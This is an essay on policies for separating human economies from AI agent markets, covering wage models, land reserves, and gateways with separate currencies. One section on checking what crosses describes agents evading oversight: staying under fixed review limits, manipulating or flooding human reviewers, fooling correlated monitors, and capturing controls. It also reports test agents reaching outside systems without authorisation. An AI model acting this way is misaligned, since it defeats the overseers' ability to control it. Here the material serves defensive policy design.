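# Keeping human economies separate from AI-run markets: policies, feasibility and costs

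## What an economic firewall against AI is and why people propose one

An economic firewall against AI is a barrier that limits what may pass between markets run by AI systems and an economy in which people do the work and make the decisions. It can be a law, a financial control, a piece of software, or a promise among members of a community. No country has built a complete one, but parts of one already work in professional licensing, company law, financial regulation and websites' rules for access.

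Suppose a town has 500 small businesses, each of which pays a local accountant $2,000 a year to prepare its accounts. An AI firm elsewhere starts selling the same work for $20. A government that wanted to keep the accountants in business could block the service by requiring a licensed person to prepare and sign every set of accounts. It could block the seller by forbidding AI firms to take customers in the town, whatever they sell. It could stop banks and the tax office from giving the software the client records it needs to prepare accounts. It could cap what local businesses may pay to AI firms each month. Or it could use company law to prevent an AI system from owning or directing an accounting firm. The choice matters because the ownership rule, for instance, would do nothing for the accountants if the AI firm had human shareholders.

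The firm's software is an AI agent if it carries out tasks such as buying, selling or negotiating by itself for a person or company. A market is AI-run when agents make most of the decisions to buy, sell and set prices. The town's market for accounting services isn't AI-run while shopkeepers still choose their own supplier, but it would be if their agents chose the supplier and negotiated the fee with the agents of rival AI firms.

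A firewall differs from both a ban on building AI and redistribution. Under a ban, nobody anywhere can buy the $20 accounts. A firewall around the town keeps them out of that town only, so other towns still buy them and the AI firm goes on improving its product. Under redistribution, every business in the town buys the cheap accounts, and the government taxes the AI firm and pays the accountants. Some policies can act as both a firewall and redistribution. A tax on each set of machine-made accounts sold in the town raises money to redistribute and, if it is high enough, also keeps the accounts out.

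### What a barrier protects

People usually propose such barriers to protect human economic autonomy. This includes at least the ability to earn a living by one's own work, to decide (as an owner, voter or customer) how land, money and labour are used, and to carry on if AI systems fail or a supplier withdraws them.

A policy can easily protect one of these and miss the others. Suppose the government taxes the AI firm's profits and sends each accountant a monthly payment equal to their lost income. The accountants can pay their rent, but they have no say in what the AI firm does next and little say in the size of next year's payment. If the service goes down in the week before the tax deadline, the town has nobody with recent practice to do its accounts. A licensing rule would keep the accountants earning, but if they all rely on AI tools to prepare the accounts they sign, an outage does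 the same damage. A small paid reserve of bookkeepers who practise without software would cover the outage but provide perhaps five jobs.

### Wages, influence and shocks

The plainest reason for separation is that people could lose their wages to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Shops stock coffee because customers have money to buy it, and that money comes mainly from work. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks the machines couldn't do. A system that can do nearly any cognitive task leaves workers fewer tasks to move to.

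Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace workers with AI even where managers would rather not. Training an accountant takes years, while running another copy of an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions when they hire people, and few equivalent costs when they use AI. Young people who see this coming have less reason to train as accountants, so the supply of skilled workers shrinks before AI has fully replaced them. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, which would mean that good pay in the early years is not evidence that wages will hold up.

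A large enough payment from the state could in principle make up for lost wages. Lost influence is harder to pay for, and here the same paper makes its more original argument, in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them on course. One is what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
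3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both of these weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so the drift spreads. A company can spend its economic power on lobbying for laws that bring it more.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme they can no longer secure what they need to live.

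This could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI system seizing power. People could even be richer than they are now for much of the process, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero.

The argument depends mostly on claim 2, and the evidence for it is historical. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was already a working democracy when it became a major oil exporter in the 1970s, and it remained one. This is somewhat reassuring for countries that would enter an AI transition as democracies. But Norway, like every oil state, still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and the worry here is about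 a state that doesn't need them for any of those jobs. The central premise is plausible, but it is untested because no such state has ever existed.

Claim 6 depends on further conditions. For people to lose their livelihood as well as their influence, AI-run firms would have to outbid them for land and energy, or stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, and governments would have to let it happen. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each step could occur but don't show that it is likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, notes that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while firms and armies still needed people for a third of their work, people would keep much of their leverage.

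The argument also counts against relying on redistribution alone. A government that taxes citizens' earnings needs those citizens to be productive and cooperative. If it collected its money from AI firms and handed it out instead, it would have leverage over the recipients, who would have little over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy no longer has to serve people directly and their welfare depends on whether the state does. The remedies they list include limits on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, which amount to a firewall. But they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit gives up, the more a firm gains by getting around it.

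Another reason for a barrier is the speed at which AI agents can trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a "sandbox economy" to emerge, made up of linked markets in which agents trade with one another faster than any person can supervise. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in US share prices. If a market of far more capable agents had open links to ordinary banks and shops, a similar failure could spread to people who never traded there. The researchers therefore want control over the market's permeability, meaning how far events on one side can affect the other. Share prices recovered most of their fall that same afternoon, so the episode is stronger evidence that machine markets can fail suddenly than that the damage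 reaches wages and shops.

This worry requires a different barrier from the other two, because a limit on how quickly money can leave an agent market might contain a crash but wouldn't protect accountants' jobs.

### The case for letting agents in

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) argue in *Beyond the Sum* that AI agents should join existing markets as participants in their own right, and that current obstacles are preventing a large gain. Both work at Fewsats, which builds payment tools for AI agents, so they have a stake in whether this happens.

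They begin with the standard account of prices. Nobody plans a city's supply of sofas, but people can still buy them because millions of people act on what they know locally and prices carry that information between them. AI agents would add traders that respond in milliseconds, run continuously, copy themselves exactly and share what one copy learns with all the others. If demand for a service jumps, a thousand new sellers can appear at once, then disappear when it falls.

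Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino argue that the obstacle for AI agents is that online services are designed for human customers. In their example, an imaginary entrepreneur named Sam turns a sales dashboard into a product. To register a web address, he fills in a form, gives his card details and types in a code from his phone. To rent servers, he clicks through menus designed for people. An agent can get stuck at any of these steps, so Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino want new systems for proving identity, finding services, connecting to them and paying.

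The argument is theoretical, but a working firewall would cost the town's 500 businesses the $990,000 a year they would otherwise save between them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to drop human workers because of the same cheap copying and tireless work that Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino present as benefits. The two camps disagree less about these facts than about who will have the income and make the decisions afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If that pattern holds, open access would favour whoever can afford the best agent.

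### How much agents buy today

Agents still buy very little, although their purchases are growing quickly from almost nothing. The 2026 holiday season was the first in which shoppers could easily get a personal agent that completes purchases, such as Meta's Muse. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) put agents' purchases over the busiest shopping week at about $20 million. Those orders went through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), and Stripe had processed $40 billion in the same period a year earlier. The agents' purchases equal about 0.05% of that total, which somewhat understates their share because Link carries only part of Stripe's agent business. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents accounted for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their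 value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

Daily spending through Stripe's agent wallet rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, with travel taking over 40% of it, Inc. Russia (2026) reported. But in the last week of October, only about 500 of some 320 million Uber rides and orders came through agents. On Black Friday, agent spending through Stripe's Link was 95% higher than on the Friday before. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites Adobe figures showing that all US online retail spending more than tripled between the same two days, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. The two series cover different things, but agents' share of spending probably fell on Black Friday.

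Even when an AI agent does the shopping, a person usually makes the final decision. In the wallet OpenAI launched for its agents on 13 November, the user checks the goods, the price and the card, then confirms each purchase, for example with a fingerprint (MediaNews, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, 2026). Walmart also planned to require approval by default, with an option to let an agent spend up to a limit such as $50 or $200. Survey results on whether people would let agents buy without approval vary with the wording of the question. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 31% said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first themselves.

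Much larger figures circulate, but they mostly count something else. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that "AI-driven commerce" will grow from roughly 3% of US online sales to 15% by 2030, but that category includes more than purchases an agent completes. Online retail is therefore still far from an AI-run market as defined above. A barrier against buying agents would interrupt hardly any trade today, so it would cost little to introduce, but its supporters also can't point to much current harm.

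High-speed share trading comes closer to the definition, though its programs are much simpler than today's agents. The tiny payments that agents make over blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, also come closer. COINTURK reports that the data firm Allium counted 68.3 million of these payments in the third quarter of 2026. They totaled $3.7 million, or about five cents each, which is too little for people to approve them one at a time.

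The agents still run into obstacles in ordinary shops. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a test in which the advertising group Dentsu gave two agents a credit card around Black Friday. They placed 22 orders worth $1,845.64. The bank flagged four of the transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests to look at its site.

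## Whether people could support themselves in an economy without AI

If AI systems end up doing most paid work, some of the people who can't compete with them could form a no-AI zone, where they go on producing for one another without using AI. An accountant in the zone might keep a baker's books and buy the baker's bread. Whether the zone could support its members also matters to people outside it, because employers would struggle to hire anyone for less than that person could earn by joining.

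The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo turned this idea into a proof in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He argues that workers' total wages can't end up lower than they were before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any valuable work given enough computing power. He assumes that the economy's computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

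The proof is short. Take a country of 100 million workers who earned $50,000 each before AGI.

1. Competitive markets arrange production so that no reshuffling of workers and computers could raise total output.
2. Imagine that one million workers, a cross-section of the old workforce, leave and produce exactly as people did before AGI.
3. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so a hundredth of the workers make a hundredth of the old output. The leavers make $50 billion.
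4. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If AGI had cut average pay to $40,000, the loss is $40 billion.
5. Their departure would therefore raise total output by $10 billion, which contradicts step 1. Average pay can't be $40,000, or anything else below $50,000.

The group has to be small because a wage measures only what the last few workers add. If half the workforce left, the rest of the economy would lose more than those people's pay.

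Nobody has to move for this to work. If pay fell to $40,000, an employer could hire people at that wage, have them work in the old way and sell $50,000 worth of goods per worker. Other employers would do the same until pay returned to $50,000. So if the proof holds, the average person has no reason to live in the zone, because pay outside is at least as good. People would need the zone only if one of the assumptions failed, and most of the likely failures would make the zone poorer too.

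*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) had already found a related result for new technology in general, namely that average wages rise as long as investment goods such as machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods.

### Steady wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo also finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero. The two results are consistent because his model ties a worker's pay to the cost of the compute that could replace her. If the compute needed to do a bookkeeper's work for a year costs $60,000, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than that. But her pay won't fall to nothing either, because hiring her frees that compute for other work.

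The outcome therefore depends on the price of compute, which in the model settles at a fixed level above zero. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and his examples include producing energy and feeding people. AI eventually performs all bottleneck tasks. From then on, doubling compute roughly doubles output, so each new chip adds about as much output as the ones before it. People may keep other work, such as hospitality or live performance, but it pays less than it would cost to automate, because otherwise firms would automate it.

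So wages stop growing while output keeps growing. If a country's total wages settle at $6 trillion and its output grows from $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion, the workers' share falls from 60% to 0.6%. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total, and labour's share of income could be no larger than that. The proof therefore doesn't resolve Kulveit and colleagues' worry about lost influence, because people could keep all their old pay and still have almost no economic influence.

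The guarantee also covers only the starting level of wages, not any later peak. Restrepo finds that if compute is plentiful and progress depends on new AI techniques, total wages can drop suddenly on the way to full automation. If average pay in a country rose from $50,000 to $90,000 and then fell back to $50,000, the guarantee would still hold. His starting point is an economy with no compute, and today's economy is well past that. Partly for this reason, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response written for the same conference, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They also doubt that markets would keep paying workers what they add to output if the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power.

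### When AI needs the land too

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, because a zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The economist Seth Benzell made the same objection on a podcast. In Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, he compares the zone to the old idea that anyone can walk into the forest and carve a knife, but a powerful enough AI might already have taken the wood.

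A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. An island has 100 workers and 100 hectares of land, and its output, in units of $100,000, equals labour^0.7 × land^0.3. Before AI, the island produces $10 million a year, of which workers receive 70% and landowners 30% in competitive markets. Then AI systems arrive that can do the work of another 900 people, with no other improvement in technology.

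| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $10.0 million | $50.1 million |
| Pay per human worker | $70,000 | $35,100 |
| Rent per hectare | $30,000 | $150,400 |
| Human wages plus land rents | $10.0 million | $18.5 million |

Pay halves because ten times as much labour now shares the same land, and 0.1^0.3 is about 0.5. The workers could try to set up a no-AI zone, but at the new rent it would only make sense for each of them to lease a tenth of a hectare. Each would produce $50,100 a year, about half the old output, and keep $35,100 after paying $15,000 in rent, exactly what they earned outside. If they already owned that land, they would keep the whole $50,100, or 72% of their old pay. With a hundredth of the land they used before, they would produce about a quarter of their former output.

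These figures depend on land's exponent. If it were 0.1, a tenth of the land would still support 79% of the old output, and a hundredth would support 63%. Better technology would also help. On the island, doubling productivity would bring pay back to $70,000. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, which he thinks limits how far wages could fall. This seems more convincing for energy than for farmland, since people can build more solar panels and reactors, though higher yields work much like extra land. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that when production needs a fixed resource such as minerals, wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation.

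In a footnote, Restrepo adds that even if land stays scarce, the sum of wages and returns to land would rise. He concludes that AGI can't make us collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." The last row of the table supports this, but it combines the incomes of people in very different positions. An islander with one hectare goes from $100,000 a year to $185,500. A tenant with no land loses half her pay, while the rent per hectare rises to five times what it was. If one family owns the whole island, it collects $15 million a year and all 100 workers are poorer.

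Song (2026) argues in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that rents don't have to rise. If automated goods get cheaper but people buy enough more of them to spend the same total, no money is left over to bid up land. The result is only suggestive, because Song relied heavily on AI for the derivations and the proofs still awaited a final manual check. The machines in the model also use no land, so the model leaves out the competition for land that would hurt the islanders.

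### Lost scale, missing tools and missing members

Even with enough land, a zone of one million people might produce less per person than an economy of 100 million. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that doubling the whole world might more than double its output, because people could specialise further. People in a small zone would be able to specialise less. If each doubling of the population raised output per person by 7%, a group a hundredth the size of the old economy would make only about 63% as much per person. A zone of 10,000 people would have enough patients for several doctors but couldn't build their scanners or make most of their drugs. It could buy these outside, as the Amish buy many things from their neighbours, but then it would depend on the economy it had left.

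Restrepo's model also includes almost no capital apart from compute, as Andrey Fradkin notes in his discussion with Benzell. Real workers who left the AI economy would need tractors, power stations and spare parts for both. Thirty years after AGI, there might be no factory making parts for tractors that people drive, and few people who know how to run such a factory.

The assumption that the people who leave are a cross-section of the workforce may be the hardest to meet in practice. Suppose a town has one surgeon earning $300,000 and ten bookkeepers earning $50,000 each, for a total of $800,000. After AGI, the surgeon earns $700,000 because AI can't yet do her work, and each bookkeeper earns $20,000. Total wages have risen to $900,000, as Restrepo predicts, but ten of the eleven workers have lost 60% of their pay. The bookkeepers would like to leave, but they would have no surgeon unless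 she joined them, and she would give up $400,000 a year by doing so.

Losses of this kind can occur in Restrepo's model. A group of workers earns a premium while only they can do some essential task, and loses it when AI takes over the last such task. If a shortage of compute is holding automation back, wages adjust gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. Wages fall suddenly if firms are instead waiting for AI to become capable enough and adopt it as soon as it does. Thompson and colleagues found that, historically, wages fell when automation mainly took over the tasks in which workers were most expert.

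### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett is much more pessimistic. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he puts the chance that human wages fall below what people need to stay alive at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125.

His argument starts from the formula Y = A × L^a × K^b, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. A competitive wage equals the output one more worker adds, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. AGI that can fully replace a person counts as added labour.

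Barnett thinks capital could be the scarce input in the short run. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking. But AGI would also help build railways and invent better ones, and he thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after it arrives.

His long-run case resembles the island. Land and energy are scarce, and only better technology can make up for that. But technology can't improve forever, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional AI worker pushes pay down. When all workers are human, pay has a floor, because people who can't afford food die and the resulting labour shortage raises wages again. AI removes this floor, so if a system that does a farmhand's work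 costs $2 a day to run, a farmhand's pay can fall towards $2 even if that is too little to buy food.

Barnett counts AI as labour, even though wages rose after earlier machines replaced workers, because AGI could by definition also do any new jobs that people moved on to. His forecast therefore depends on AI replacing people completely. If customers insist on a human nurse, or the law requires one, nurses can keep earning a living however many AI systems there are. Barnett says his odds already allow for such laws and preferences.

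The long-run argument is fairly strong if one accepts complete replacement, but it can't support the 1 in 3 figure for 2045, which is best read as a personal guess. Barnett believes we are still far from the physical limits of technology, so a crash within 20 years would have to come from the short-run shortage of capital. He describes the simple version of the capital-shortage argument as imprecise and potentially misleading.

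Others who have thought about similar models guess very differently. Benzell initially gave a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71% after working through Restrepo's paper. Fradkin said 80% during the conversation, though the episode's written summary lists him as agnostic. Benzell expects people to keep at least some paid work, such as the priest's role in a Jewish ceremony where a father pays him five silver coins to redeem a first-born son, though a rabbi would have to decide whether a robot could take the priest's place.

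Barnett's forecast is also about wages, not living standards. He is broadly optimistic that investments, government support and charity will keep people comfortable, although he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer this kind of pessimism with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties produce most if each does the work for which it gives up least. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) applies it to a world where AI is better than people at everything. In his example, a certain amount of compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. The compute therefore goes to engineering, and a human doctor sees the patient, even though the human's appointment is worth only $200.

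Comparative advantage determines who does the work but not how much it pays. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that the amount needed for an AI medical appointment is worth only $5 in its best other use. The AI appointment then costs $5, and a human one that does a fifth as much good is worth about $1. The doctor may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she can't live on what it pays. Barnett makes the same point in general terms, and Restrepo's rule that the cost of compute caps pay leads to the same conclusion.

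Smith replies that compute won't become cheap in this sense, because a richer society will always find valuable new uses for it. Restrepo's model partly supports him. In it, the value of compute eventually stops falling, but only if growth never runs into a shortage of something else. On the island, when labour grows tenfold, a worker's output loses half its value, whether the worker is an AI or a person. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory of trade, where the principle comes from, never required both sides to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set the price of both.

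Smith's essay acknowledges the exception. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars replaced them because city land and the time people spent caring for horses were worth more in other uses. People and AI both need energy, and the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until other people can't afford fuel or food. Smith notes that markets have had similar effects before. Farm businesses take most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. A commenter under *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that it would make more economic sense to use the resources that keep people alive to produce more AI labour.

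### Reserving land and energy for people

Smith thinks governments would step in before that happened, either by limiting the resources AI may use or by taxing its owners. When he reposted the essay two years later, he presented it as a case for some limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. He isn't sure such a limit will be necessary. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, so chip production may limit AI well before energy does.

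Suppose the island's government reserves 10 of the 100 hectares for people working without AI and charges them no rent. Each worker's income rises from $35,100 to $50,100, and landowners lose $1.5 million a year in rent. A reserve this small only transfers income from landowners to workers. Total output doesn't change, because people were already using about a tenth of the land.

Restoring workers' incomes to $70,000 would take about 30 hectares. The AI systems would then have less land, and total output would fall by about 3%. Workers would gain a total of $3.5 million a year, while landowners would lose about $2.5 million and the owners of the AI about $2.3 million. That is a small loss of output for doubling workers' incomes, but the island example makes the policy look better than it would in a real economy. It ignores the lost economies of scale and the tools people would lack, and it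 assumes the human economy can run on land and labour alone.

Smith doesn't say how the law would work, but it could take at least two forms. A cap would limit the land or electricity that data centres may use and leave the rest to the market. This would be fairly easy to enforce, because large data centres are hard to hide, and it would hold down prices for everyone else. But it wouldn't guarantee anyone a share, and a rich household could still outbid a poor one for the remaining land. An entitlement would give each person a fixed amount, such as a third of a hectare or ten kilowatt-hours of electricity a day at the old price.

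The government has to decide whether people may sell their entitlements. If it allows sales, everyone gains a share of the rents, but people short of money will sell, and the land will be used for data centres. If it bans sales, people keep their land but can't make trades that would benefit both sides. Song finds the same drawback in non-transferable claims on scarce goods.

The ban on selling would also be hard to enforce. With 30 hectares reserved on the island, one more hectare adds about $69,000 a year to what the zone produces, but an AI firm would pay $180,000 a year to rent it, so the farmer and the firm both gain from a secret sublease. Electricity is even easier to pass on. If households pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and AI firms pay $1.50, a family that uses its daily 10 kilowatt-hours to run a firm's server in the basement saves the firm $13.50 a day, and the meter reading is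 the same as if the family had heated the house.

People could also follow every rule about land and still sell its produce outside the zone. A farmer on reserved land can grow wheat without AI and ship it to whoever pays most. If buyers in the AI economy have driven up the price of grain, the farmer's neighbours will have to pay the higher price too or go without. To keep food affordable for people who don't farm, the government would have to restrict exports as well as land use. It would then need to stop farmers from switching to crops it hadn't restricted. Each control moves the zone closer to autarky, with no outside trade, and makes the loss of scale worse.

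## Separate markets for AI agents, with controlled crossings

A government could create a separate market for AI agents instead of setting land and energy aside for people. The agents would trade with one another in this market, and money, goods and data could enter or leave only at controlled points called gateways. Tomašev and colleagues describe how such a market might work in *Virtual Agent Economies*.

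They sort agent markets by two features. The first is origin. People can build a market on purpose (an "intentional" market), or it can grow out of many separate decisions to use agents (an "emergent" one). The second is permeability, which runs from sealed to fully open. Either origin can go with either kind of boundary:

| | Sealed | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A test market where agents bid for imaginary contracts with play money | A trial in which agents trade electricity for a real university campus |
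| Emergent | Agents that pay one another in tokens no shop or bank accepts | Shopping agents that use their owners' cards on ordinary websites |

The shopping agents are the closest to what exists now, and Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading for a much larger market of the same kind. They point out that an emergent, fully open market is in practice the same as agents joining the existing economy. An emergent market could also become partly sealed without anyone planning it, if people and agents found it hard enough to pay each other.

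A sealed market is useful for testing agents before they do risky work, but Tomašev and colleagues say a completely sealed economy "would be useless". Agents inside it could design a cheaper water pump, but nobody outside could buy it. To be useful beyond testing, an agent economy needs some crossings, so the practical choice is how many to allow and what to let through.

No single person or company decides how permeable the boundary between the agent market and the human economy is. Suppose nine of a country's ten banks refuse to deal with the agent market, but the tenth invests heavily in it and also borrows from the other nine. If the agent market collapses and the tenth bank can't repay its loans, the other nine lose money even though they refused to deal with that market. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, and they expect the market to end up open by default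 because coordinating is difficult. The same problem arises between countries.

Permeability also depends on how much of the economy agents handle. If they handle 1% of a country's food orders, shops can survive a week without them, but at 80%, a failure in the agent market empties shelves even if no money crosses the boundary that week.

### Following one sale through the gateway

Suppose a baker in the town from the first section wants her annual accounts done by an AI system. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving agents a currency of their own, and the same group adds many of the other controls in a later paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*). With made-up numbers, the sale could go like this:

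1. The baker registers her agent, which gets a digital identity tied to her legal one. Every other agent in the market has an owner on record too.
2. She pays $50 at the gateway and receives 50 credits, which her agent can spend only inside the market.
3. Her agent asks for offers and accepts one from a bookkeeping agent for 20 credits. The bookkeeping agent pays a third agent 2 credits to read her scanned receipts.
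4. A smart contract, which is a program that releases a payment once certain conditions hold, keeps the 20 credits until a separate AI judge has approved the accounts. The bookkeeping agent has also put down a deposit, which it loses if an overseer finds that it was careless or dishonest.
5. A person checks the accounts, and they leave the market for the tax office.
6. The bookkeeping agent's owner takes the 18 credits to the gateway and exchanges them for dollars, up to a daily limit. A person reviews unusually large withdrawals.

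The special currency matters in steps 2 and 6. If agents traded in dollars from ordinary bank accounts, a fault in the agent market could reach those accounts within seconds. With credits, money has to pass through the gateway, where someone can slow or stop it.

The town's accountants still lose the baker's business in step 5, when the accounts leave the agent market, even if the gateway never pays out a dollar. To protect their wages, the government would also have to restrict the goods and services that leave the market. Tomašev and colleagues describe the loss of human jobs to activity inside an open agent market as perhaps its biggest challenge, and they propose training and a stronger safety net instead of a tighter boundary.

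The human check in step 5 would bring back a little of the lost work. If a local accountant spent one hour a year on each of the town's 500 businesses, the checks would take 500 hours, or a bit more than a quarter of a full-time job.

A separate currency could also make agents' bargaining power more equal. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources in an auction where everyone starts with the same amount of money. For example, a city could give each resident 100 credits a month to bid for time on shared computers. Someone with a large translation job might spend all 100 on one night, while a neighbour spreads hers over small tasks. The division passes Dworkin's test if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

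The equal auction only works if people can't buy many more credits at the gateway. If credits cost $1 each and there is no limit, a resident with $10,000 to spare can outbid a hundred neighbours combined. The auction therefore needs a much tighter boundary than the baker's purchase does. Even then, a more capable agent might get more out of the same 100 credits, as Tomašev and colleagues admit.

### Checking what crosses

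*Distributional AGI Safety* mainly addresses a different danger, that many limited agents working together could become as capable as a general AI without anyone noticing. It therefore proposes a stricter boundary. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, with no free access to the web. People would verify each payment, message or code execution before it affected the outside world.

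Tomašev and colleagues call the weakness of this design "the leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but something harmful could escape through any channel that lets it do so. They concede that human checks may not be enough, since a very capable system could manipulate the reviewers or send them more than they can read.

People could not check every payment even at today's volumes. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 68.3 million blockchain payments that agents made in the third quarter of 2026 would take about 570,000 hours, or nearly 1,200 people working full time for three months. Each reviewer would check payments worth about $3,100 in total over that time, which is probably less than their wages.

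One solution is to have machines do most of the checking. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes AI overseers that watch all trades and flag suspicious ones. A second automated system can then freeze the account or payment while it gathers evidence, and human experts see only the hardest or most serious cases. This is much more practical, but the experts now depend on the AI overseers to find the cases they review.

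Agents can also evade fixed rules. If people review every withdrawal over $1,000, an agent can take out $99,900 in a hundred payments of $999. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just under any fixed limit, so they want some of the triggers for review to change and to stay secret, as in a financial audit. But then an honest firm can't know in advance whether its payroll money will arrive on time.

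Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: the market's own rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. How much the layers help depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the monitor, the AI judge and the safety tester are copies of the same model, a trick that fools one will probably fool the others, and the true figure could be close to one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues say that layered defences would be robust enough if failures are "largely uncorrelated". That would be hard to achieve when a few companies supply most of the models.

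In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation, so nobody should assume that a technical boundary will hold.

Whoever runs the gateway can decide which agents may trade and whose money gets out. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI systems themselves, could capture these controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. A single gateway is easier to monitor than hundreds, but also more valuable to capture. For people worried about losing influence over the economy, a gateway run by one AI company might be worse than no gateway.

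Strict checks can also drive business away. An agent that passes every test will be slower and cost more to run than one that skips them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. This might work for surgery or bridge design, where buyers fear a disaster. It seems less likely to work for the baker's accounts, which the uncertified agent usually gets right for $15.

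### What a limit on conversion does

Suppose a country's firms hold 100 million credits, which they bought for $1 each. The gateway lets the value of at most 2 million credits cross in each direction per day. One night, a fault causes agents to bid against one another for computing power, and they promise to pay 40 million credits more than they have.

If the agents could draw on their owners' bank accounts, those accounts could lose $40 million by morning. With the limit, they lose at most $2 million. But the firms could still lose the $100 million in credits they already held, so the worst possible loss falls only from $140 million to $102 million. Limiting the firms' combined holdings to 20 million credits would help more, reducing the worst loss that night to $22 million.

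Even this assumes that the debts stay inside the market. If the law holds owners responsible for what their agents promise, creditors can sue them for the unpaid 38 million. The government could prevent this by limiting each owner's liability to the credits in the agent's account. Owners would then have less reason to supervise their agents, because someone else would bear part of the losses their agents caused.

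The limit also makes it harder to withdraw money. If all the firms want their money back the next day, paying out 100 million credits takes 50 days. A firm that needs dollars for wages on Friday may not get them in time. Owners who know about the limit have a reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, which could start the rush the limit was supposed to contain.

Some of them will sell their credits privately instead. Suppose they are so keen to leave that they offer 1.3 credits for a dollar, while the gateway still pays a dollar for each credit. Anyone with permission to withdraw can then buy 1,300 credits for $1,000 and redeem them at the gateway for $1,300. If the gap lasts, the right to withdraw 2 million credits a day is worth about $460,000 a day, or $168 million a year. People would have good reason to register fake businesses, bribe the gateway's staff or lobby for a bigger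 allowance.

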